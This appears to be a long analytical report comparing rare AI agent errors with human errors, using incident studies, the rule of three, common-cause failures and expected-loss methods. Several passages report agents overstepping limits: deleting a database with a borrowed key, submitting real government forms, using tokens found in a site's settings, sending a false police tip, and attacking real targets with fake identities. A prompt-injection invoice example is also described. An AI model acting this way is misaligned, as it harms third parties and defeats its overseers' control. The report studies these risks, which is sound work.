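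Wrong-target errors also make up a sizeable share of agents' reported accidents. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 incidents as offline tests, each with a control version that removed the supposed cause. HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* reports that 23 of 72 cases that did real harm came from acting on the wrong target. Another 21 happened because agents could take serious actions without confirmation or limits. Repeating a rule such as "don't change this" in the user's request did not prevent most of the harm.

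These are shares of reported incidents, not rates, but the tests give a rough idea of how hard the traps are to avoid. The worst of five current models repeated the original harm in about 30% of the tests. The researchers eventually reproduced 96 of the 108 (89%), but this is not a failure rate because they did so partly by trying weaker models and adjusting the set-up.

The PocketOS deletion is harder to match with a human case. Plenty of engineers have broken rules to get a job done, including by borrowing a credential that was lying around. Far fewer would respond to a login error by deleting storage with somebody else's key, without asking a colleague or checking what was on the volume. This is probably a human-atypical error, but no one has counted how often engineers do the same in that position, so any estimate of how much more often agents do it is a guess.

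Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and make things worse. He gives no figures, and the cases above only partly support him. The agents that deleted the developer's files and Baude's notes both reported what they had done unprompted.

### When the permitted route is blocked

The PocketOS agent's trouble began when its login failed. Similar obstacles appear in a report that Anthropic published on 9 October 2026 about its models' unintended actions on real websites. In one test, a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times during the evaluation, when the practice form failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real government site and submitted the real form, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. In another test, Mythos 5 had trouble clicking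 through a local government's property map, so it used access tokens it found in the site's settings to get the data directly.

Anthropic sees a common tendency in these incidents for the model to look for a way around an impossible task or broken tool instead of stopping to report the problem. Agents that invent a value after a tool failure are responding to the same kind of obstacle. Whether an agent invents a value or looks for a workaround probably depends on the options it has. For example, an agent that can't read a receipt can make up an amount, while one that can't log in may find another credential.

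Some of these errors are ones a person could also make. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final confirmation but repeatedly submitted the form, apparently because it expected one more screen, as someone might on an unfamiliar booking site.

The same model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not expressly bar it from submitting forms. A list of prohibitions will always have gaps like this, since nobody would think to tell a temporary worker, for example, not to invent a witness statement.

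Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the police's system had marked the tip as spam. But the model sent the tip on 18 July, and the police didn't hear about it until October. If a developer can take that long to find such an action in its own tests, an office where no one reads the logs may never find one.

### Rates with a denominator

Measuring how often agents act outside their scope requires monitoring or tests rather than incident lists. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from both. It reports that in Anthropic's monitoring, the model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

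A completion is one response from the model, and a run can contain dozens. If an agent bypassed a restriction in 0.01% of completions, this would happen in about one in 170 runs of 60 completions each. An office with 1,000 such runs a month could then have up to six cases. The true number may be well below that, and many cases would be trivial, but monitoring can also miss some.

Tests give much higher figures because testers choose situations likely to lead to destructive actions. In one set of coding tests, Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, acted destructively 40–48% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 18–25% of the time. The testers wrote the start of the agent's response, which can push a model towards actions it would not have started on its own. On another test, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. Newer models did better on both, but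 Mythos Preview's rate ranged from 0.8% to 25% depending on the test.

A very large denominator can also make a risk look negligible. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for evaluations in which a model had reached the open internet. Dividing four by 481 million could understate the risk, because it would count every transcript searched as an opportunity for an attack, including any in which the model had nothing to attack.

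In those evaluations, the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real companies' systems. Security professionals given the same false assurance might well have done the same, at least at first. These attacks therefore can't count as errors that people would not make without evidence that a person would have realised sooner that the targets were real. One unreleased model did stop when it recognised that its target was real.

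### The UK institute's 122 runs

The clearest published count of serious out-of-scope actions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested seven models on a security challenge in simulated computer networks in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the simulation, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

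Ten in 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. The average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

The split follows from AISI's statement that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run. The intervals assume that runs are independent, but these were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one, and the real uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

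AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour. A mistake in the set-up also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope. This would have made them more likely to go outside it, but some agents with correct instructions did so too. The 8% figure is therefore not an estimate for office agents, which normally have their filters on and aren't asked to break into anything.

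AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed the instruction. A professional hired to test a network would know this without being told. It is unclear whether the agents knew it, because AISI found mixed evidence on when they understood that their targets were real. AISI published no runs by human testers for comparison.

### Prompt injection and phishing

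Sometimes an outsider requests the unwanted action through prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a line in tiny print telling the reader to send future payments to a new account. A clerk would find the line odd, but an agent receives the invoice and its user's request as text in the same input, and may treat the line as a command too.

Developers have reduced the success rate of these attacks. When Anthropic announced a browser agent in August 2025, it reported that attacks in its tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different test. These figures are already out of date, and attackers adapt too, so none of them is a safe estimate for an agent in use today.

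Phishing is the nearest human equivalent. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system through ten simulated phishing campaigns. Fewer than 2% clicked on a fake request to update a password, but about 31% did on a supposed change to the holiday policy, so the human rate depended heavily on the wording of the email.

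The numbers for agents and people are similar, but they are a poor way to compare how easily each is fooled. An attack on an agent counts as successful when the agent carries out the planted instruction, while a click on a link only starts a phishing attack, and many people who click go no further. Testers also tend to develop their attacks against the models and keep those that work, whereas the phishing emails were sent to employees as written.

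How often an agent is fooled depends as much on how many malicious documents it reads as on how often it obeys them. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of the malicious documents it reads and meets 50 a month, because it opens every attachment and web page its work involves. It will be fooled about once every two months. A clerk who falls for 10% of phishing emails but receives only two a month will be fooled about once every five months.

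People can also fall for more elaborate deceptions than a bad link. Tech Trenches reports that, by Binance's own account, one way attackers got into the company before a $6.3 billion theft in October 2026 was through an engineer who took a fake job interview and ran its "technical test" on a work computer. But an attacker who wants to fool a second engineer has to start again, and that engineer may be more suspicious or have been warned by the first. A planted sentence that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others.

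## Estimating errors too rare to appear in a test

An agent that deletes a live database once in every 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of completing a 100-run trial without deleting one, so the trial can't reliably distinguish it from an agent that never does. To tell the two apart, a tester needs either far more runs or an assumption that links the rare error to something more common.

### The rule of three

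Suppose an agent makes a serious error with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no such error in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true error rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such trials would have no errors, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations.

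| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate | What that rate means at 1,000 runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 failures a month |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | One failure about every three months |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | One failure about every 28 years |

Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule of three to trials with more than 30 cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper limit after n error-free runs as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 12 runs, that is 22%, while the rule gives 25%.

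The rule also gives the number of runs needed to compare an agent with people. If people make an error once in 100,000 attempts, an agent needs 300,000 runs without an error to show that it does no worse. If it makes one error, it needs about 474,000 runs in total.

The figure is an upper limit on the error rate rather than an estimate of it. The limit is ten times as high for an agent with 100 clean runs as for one with 1,000, but that doesn't mean the first agent is ten times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing or combining such limits can give incoherent results. For example, a tester who saw none of ten kinds of error in 100 runs might set a limit of 3% for each kind and add them to get 30%. But the 100 runs contained none of these errors, so the limit for all ten together is still 3%.

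The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble the real work and that the tester notices every failure. Repeated runs on one invoice tend to end the same way, so five runs on each of 20 invoices may provide little more information than 20 independent trials. In that case, the limit would rise from 3% to 14%. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

### What testing cannot prove

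Engineers ran into this limit long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, about one failure in 10 billion hours, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

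Finding and fixing faults improves software, but with diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports figures from testing a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and help less. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

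Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t ÷ (t + s) chance of running another s hours without failing. Counting runs instead of hours, an agent with 1,000 clean runs has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9% chance of completing another 10,000. Good evidence that failures are rare would improve these odds. A developer's past successes add only a little, since by a similar formula, if its first nine products were safe, the tenth has a 91% chance of being safe.

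The same problem arises with driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they match human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that driverless cars match human drivers on those.

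Testing can still establish more modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who don't measure it when they could may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also describe a favourable case, in which a system handles one input a month but each input takes only a tenth of a second to test, so sixteen days of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion target.

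Some office work is closer to this case than to flight control. An agent that does the payroll once a month can rehearse it hundreds of times a day. But somebody has to check whether each result is right, a difficulty Butler and Finelli also mention. Showing that an error occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without the error, and at five minutes per check that is 250 hours of work.

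### Ways round the limit

Evaluators can count near misses, which are more common than disasters. Suppose an agent tries to delete something outside its task in 20 of 10,000 runs, and permission limits block every attempt. If one attempt in 50 would have destroyed something irreplaceable, then without those limits the agent would cause a serious loss about once in 25,000 runs.

That estimate is only as reliable as the assumed ratio of one in 50. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American roads have about 170 reported crashes for every death, but a driverless car that mostly avoided minor crashes would have fewer crashes per death. Similarly, training an agent to avoid small, visible errors could reduce near misses without reducing disasters.

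Testers can also oversample the cases where failure is more likely, then weight the results by how common those cases are. Suppose 2% of an office's receipts are blurred. A tester gives the agent 500 blurred receipts and 500 clear ones, and it invents 20 amounts, all on blurred receipts. Its error rate on blurred receipts is 4%, which adds 0.02 × 4% = 0.08 percentage points to the error rate on all receipts. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 20 blurred receipts and, on average, less than one invented amount.

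This approach relies on the tester knowing where the failures are. The 500 clear receipts produced no errors, but the true error rate on clear receipts, which make up 98% of the work, could still be as high as 0.6%. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the receipts that seemed safe.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the model itself. They alter its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and collect answers from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so an answer that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a hundredth of an answer. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples,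 and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

The method requires that the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The tests covered single answers, not long runs of actions.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single attempt can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, choosing its most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

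In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the worst requests will be in a much larger deployment. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests, so the probabilities themselves rise.

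For example, suppose the riskiest request in ten has a probability of 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) and the riskiest in 100 has a probability of 10⁻³ (0.1%). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, it will be 2.25 for the riskiest request in 1,000 and about 1.7 for the riskiest in 10,000, which gives probabilities of 0.56% and 2%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of misuse tests, 72% were that close, but 34% of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the original sample and assumed that later requests would resemble the earlier ones. Each forecast also depends on the ten highest values in the test, so a few odd requests can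 distort it. This kind of extrapolation cannot predict a failure that requires conditions absent from the test, such as a cloud provider that deletes the backups along with the data.

The last option is staged release, in which the agent starts with a small share of the work and gets more as evidence accumulates. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an office with 1,000 clean runs should try another 1,000 before it tries 10,000. Staging limits how many failures can happen before somebody stops the agent, though it doesn't make any single run safer. It works only if the early work resembles the later work, somebody notices failures before the next increase, and the office could recover from the worst single failure. For example, if the agent invented amounts and nobody discovered them for six months, the office would keep giving it more work in the meantime.

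### Driverless taxis against human drivers

Automated driving offers the best measurements of how a machine's rare errors compare with people's, because companies record both crashes and miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In the first, which covers 7.1 million miles, the taxis had a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes than human drivers and an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. The second, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and separates eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

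*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. In both the crash data and the claims, the reduction was larger for the more severe outcome, which is encouraging.

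The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so cars no safer than people would have a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Over that distance, the chance would be 11%, so even a record of no deaths would not meet the usual 95% standard.

The results also depend on the human baseline. The national death rate includes motorcycles and rural highways, while Waymo's taxis have driven mostly in cities. Kusano and colleagues' first study adjusted for the type of vehicle and road, and for crashes that people never report. The adjustment for unreported crashes can be large. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, which rises to 382 when estimated unreported crashes are included. Self-driving cars that crashed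 at half the higher rate would show no improvement over the lower one.

Waymo researchers wrote both crash studies, so independent checks are valuable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage figures and covers every company that files crash reports. It can't show how often driverless cars crash, but its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found.

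Some of the remaining errors don't look like those a careful driver would make. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Human drivers do this too, and Waymo's cars may not do it more often. But Waymo's cars shared the same fault until an update corrected it, whereas people pass school buses for different reasons and on different days. Crash comparisons were unlikely to reveal the fault, because a car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody.

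### A thousand copies of one worker

A common-cause error is one flaw that makes many copies of the same agent fail in the same way. Suppose an office uses a thousand copies of one model to process 100,000 invoices a month, and each wrong invoice costs $100. In the first scenario, each invoice has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. In the second, the agents normally make no errors, but each month there is a 1% chance that something changes, such as a supplier's invoice format, and every copy misreads it, getting 10,000 invoices wrong before anybody notices.

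| | Independent errors | Common-cause error |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss in a typical month | About $10,000 | $0 |
| Worst month in ten years | About $12,500 | $1 million or more (70% chance), otherwise $0 |
| Chance of a year without errors | Practically zero | 89% |

In the second scenario, the agents would probably look perfect in a year's trial. A tester who treated the 1.2 million clean invoices as independent would put the error rate below 2.5 per million, but the true average is 1,000 per million. The flaw would have only 12 chances to appear, one each month, so the trial would show only that the flaw's monthly probability is below 22%.

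An office might try to avoid this by taking a majority vote among several different models, an idea Butler and Finelli discuss for conventional software. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, a majority vote would fail on about three inputs in a trillion when their failures are independent, but on one in a million when they always fail together.

Separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every program, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

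Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time on one set of benchmark results, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

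*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of those, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

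These are multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers and often include a tempting one. People might choose it too, and the figures for models alone don't show whether models share errors more than people do. Models' errors could also overlap less in agent work, where a task can go wrong in many more ways.

An office shouldn't assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors. Suppose an agent gets 5% of invoices wrong and an AI reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of invoices go out wrong. But if the reviewer shares the misconception behind half of the errors, it will miss all of that half. If it also misses 10% of the rest, it will miss 55% of the errors overall, and 2.75% of invoices will go out wrong.

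### Why incident lists cannot give rates

A list of incidents is not enough to estimate an agent's incident rate, because it leaves out the number of runs. Suppose a list contains 20 incidents for an agent that did 10 million runs and five for an agent that did 500,000. The first agent had two reported incidents per million runs and the second had ten. Counts of car crashes have the same problem. Most crash reports about driver-assistance systems involve Tesla, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

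The numerator is unreliable too, because an incident reaches a list only if somebody notices it, blames the agent and makes it public. A deleted database is more likely to be listed than an invented invoice amount. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials. This can make the side effect seem more common than it is, but the number of patients is known.

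Calculating failure rates for agents would require developers and large users to report every failure above a set severity, and the number of runs for each model version and type of task. They would also have to say how they searched for failures, since a company that reads its logs will find more failures than one that waits for complaints.

Reports should give a separate count of the runs in which the agent could have done the harm, such as those with access to live data. They should also group failures that share a cause. If one faulty update leads to 400 wrong payments, that is one event with 400 consequences. Counting the payments as 400 separate errors would hide how bad a month with another such event could be.

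## Weighing the error classes and deciding

To decide whether to delegate a task, a person has to weigh together how often each kind of error occurs, how much harm it does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is what errors will cost on average over a long period:

expected loss = (frequency × uncaught share × cost), summed over all error classes, + cost of review

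Suppose an office handles 10,000 refunds a month, reviews none of them, and catches no errors before they do harm. Clerks make a minor error, such as misspelling a name, in 2% of refunds and send the wrong amount in 1%. They permanently delete the office's payment records once in 10 million refunds. An agent makes the first two errors half as often but permanently deletes the records once in 100,000 refunds.

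| Error | Cost of each | Clerks' rate | Clerks' monthly loss | Agent's rate | Agent's monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | $5 | 2% | $1,000 | 1% | $500 |
| Wrong amount | $40 | 1% | $4,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 |
| Deleted records | $200,000 | 1 in 10 million | $200 | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $5,200 | | $22,500 |

The agent gets only 1.5% of refunds wrong, compared with 3% for the clerks, but its expected loss is more than four times theirs. The office might not notice this for a long time, because the agent deletes the records in only about one month in ten. In the other nine, it loses about $2,500 while the clerks lose about $5,000. The agent has a 55% chance of getting through its first six months without a deletion, and the office would probably then think that delegating the work had been a good decision.

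Suppose the office makes deletion reversible, for example with a 48-hour delay like the one Railway added after the PocketOS incident, so that a deletion costs only $2,000 in staff time. The agent's expected loss drops to $2,700, while the clerks' drops only slightly, to $5,002. The agent is now the cheaper choice, even though it is no more careful. An office that uses the agent should be willing to pay up to $19,800 a month for the ability to undo deletions.

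Without an undo, the agent would have to delete the records far less often to match the clerks' cost. Its ordinary errors cost $2,500 a month, $2,700 less than the clerks' total. At $200,000 per deletion, that difference would cover 0.0135 deletions a month, or one in about 740,000 refunds. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take about 2.2 million trials without a deletion, which is as many refunds as the office handles in 18 years.

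The result also depends heavily on the rate of the rare error, which the office is unlikely to know well. If the agent deletes the records once in a million refunds instead of once in 100,000, its expected loss is $4,500, which is less than the clerks'. An office should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible rates for the rare error. If the two rates lead to different decisions, the office should look for a safeguard against the error instead of a better estimate of its rate.

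These totals leave out the cost of doing the work. If the agent saved more than $1.73 per refund in wages, it would be cheaper on average even with irreversible deletions. But the office pays nothing for deletions in most months and $200,000 in a bad one, so a firm that would go bankrupt in the bad month can't rely on the $20,000 monthly average. Common-cause errors raise the same problem because they can spoil thousands of refunds at once.

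### Severity-frequency matrices

Many offices can't put a dollar figure on each kind of error. They can still use a severity-frequency matrix, which sorts errors into a few levels of severity and a few of frequency and attaches a response to each combination. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt four severity levels from an American military safety standard for use with agents:

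| Level | Effect of the failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Undermines the whole process | Escalate immediately and halt automated processing |
| Critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses something significant | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | Leaves the result worse but usable | Check a sample from time to time |
| Negligible | Has almost no effect | Handle automatically or defer |

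Boston and colleagues tried this on an early-stage auditing system that processed made-up documents in 220 runs. The method sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking, so people reviewed about one finding in 43. However, the monitoring couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. They conclude that faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the planted errors. The test shows that the method reduces reviewers' workload, but not that reviewers see the errors that matter. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, a company in this field.

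A matrix can also hide large differences within a single cell. If the lowest frequency level is "less than once in 10,000", the refund agent's deletions and the clerks' fall in the same cell, even though the agent's deletions cost a hundred times as much.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a more detailed method that engineers use to find weaknesses before an accident. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual steps. Analysts list what each part of a system has to do and how it could fail, then trace the causes and effects of each failure. They score each failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, they propose ways to prevent the failure or reduce its effects.

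In the refund office, one function might be removing duplicate customer records. The agent could delete the whole table instead, perhaps because its login allows far more than the task needs, and the office would no longer know whom it had paid. Writing this down before the agent starts work is useful even if nobody can estimate how often this would happen, because it shows that the login needs changing.

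The detection score also draws attention to failures that people tend to overlook. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system whose training rewards tricking its reviewers. This failure is unlikely but catastrophic and extremely hard to detect, so it ranks near the top of the list. An invented refund amount would also score high on detection, but it would do far less harm.

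The weak point of FMEA is that it multiplies ranks, which show which of two failures is worse but not by how much. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in radiotherapy, includes a table of the percentages behind the ranks. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 for occurrence doubles the frequency, from 0.01% to 0.02%, while the same step for detection makes the failure 20 times as likely to go unnoticed, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

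Suppose two equally severe failures differ in their ranks. One has rank 2 for occurrence and rank 1 for detection, and the other has the reverse. They get the same risk priority number, but the first occurs unnoticed about once in 50 million cases and the second about once in 5 million. The radiotherapy group acknowledges that the method is quantitative only in that it makes a formal comparison based on numbers.

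An office that knows the percentages should multiply them instead of the ranks. If it has only ranks, it should look at every failure in the top severity level, whatever the product of its ranks, because a failure with severity 10 and a 1 on the other two scales gets a product of 10, while one with severity 2 and a 5 on the other two gets 50.

### Absolute limits

An absolute limit sets a maximum rate for a type of failure, however much money the system saves. For example, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests that agents working unsupervised in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at stake, will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. According to the same paper,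 no current agent comes close.

A single limit on all errors would be a poor rule for the refund office. The agent gets 98.5% of refunds right and the clerks get 97%, so both would fail even the looser limit. If the office applied the limit only to deletions, the agent's rate of one in 100,000 would just meet the stricter limit, but the agent would still lose $20,000 a month.

A better limit is based on how much damage the office could survive. If it can accept one irreversible deletion in 50 years, during which it handles 6 million refunds, the limit is one in 6 million refunds. Showing that the agent meets this limit would take about 18 million trials without such a deletion. No office will run that many trials, so the office should remove the agent's ability to delete records.

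### The Princeton safety score

Tests of agent safety rarely weight errors by severity, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues do so in the safety part of their reliability study:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each task, looks for broken rules and rates each violation from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 get a weight of 0.25, ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 get 0.5, and anything higher gets 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts. The weights are more lenient than they look, because the model's instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as "high" severity, with exposing personal data as an example, but violations in that range get a weight of only 0.5.

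In τ-bench's airline tasks, the rules require the agent to make only authorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity and resist attempts to talk it out of the airline's policies. Every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The study didn't include human agents, so it doesn't show whether airline staff would have got more refunds right.

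The weights matter a great deal when a few errors are very expensive. An agent with minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, and so does an agent with severe violations in 2.5% of tasks (1 − 0.025 × 1). These weights treat a severe violation as four times as bad as a minor one, but in the refund office the worst error costs 40,000 times as much. There, the first agent would lose an average of 50 cents per refund and the second $5,000.

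The safety score is more useful when split into its two parts, how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. On Princeton's tracker, one agent succeeds in 79.0% of runs and another in 74.6%. The first breaks a rule in about 6% of tasks, compared with 2% for the second, and its violations are about twice as severe on average. It therefore does about six times as much harm per task, weighted by severity, but the overall safety scores, 0.97 and 0.99, look almost equal.

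Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. They argue that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They are right, but their safety score has the same problem, since that agent would score 0.99. An office should therefore set a separate limit for severe violations. The 26 airline tasks are far too few to show whether an agent meets a strict limit.

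### What review costs

Review can use up most of the time an agent saves. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the work from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so a professional would redo the other 61% of tasks, which adds an average of 0.61 × 404 = 246 minutes per task. Together with the review and a few minutes for the model to run, the total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. GPT-5 would seem 90 times as fast if review and redone work weren't counted.

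With these times, a model needs a win rate of at least 28% to save any time. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work slower. Even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. The 84.9% of wins and ties that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 would make it about 2.3 times as fast, if ties count as good enough and review takes as long as it did in 2025.

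Some of the assumptions make the model look worse than it is. A professional can often tell the model what to fix, and gets quicker at reviewing with practice. The calculation also leaves out the review that human work often needs. Other assumptions are too favourable. The formula assumes the reviewer recognises every inadequate result, and it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes.

That last omission could cancel the savings. Using GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. At most one in 55 of its deliverables was catastrophic, by the severity grades described earlier. If reviewers missed a tenth of those, up to one task in 550 would end in catastrophe. At that rate, the savings would disappear if each catastrophe cost more than about $30,000.

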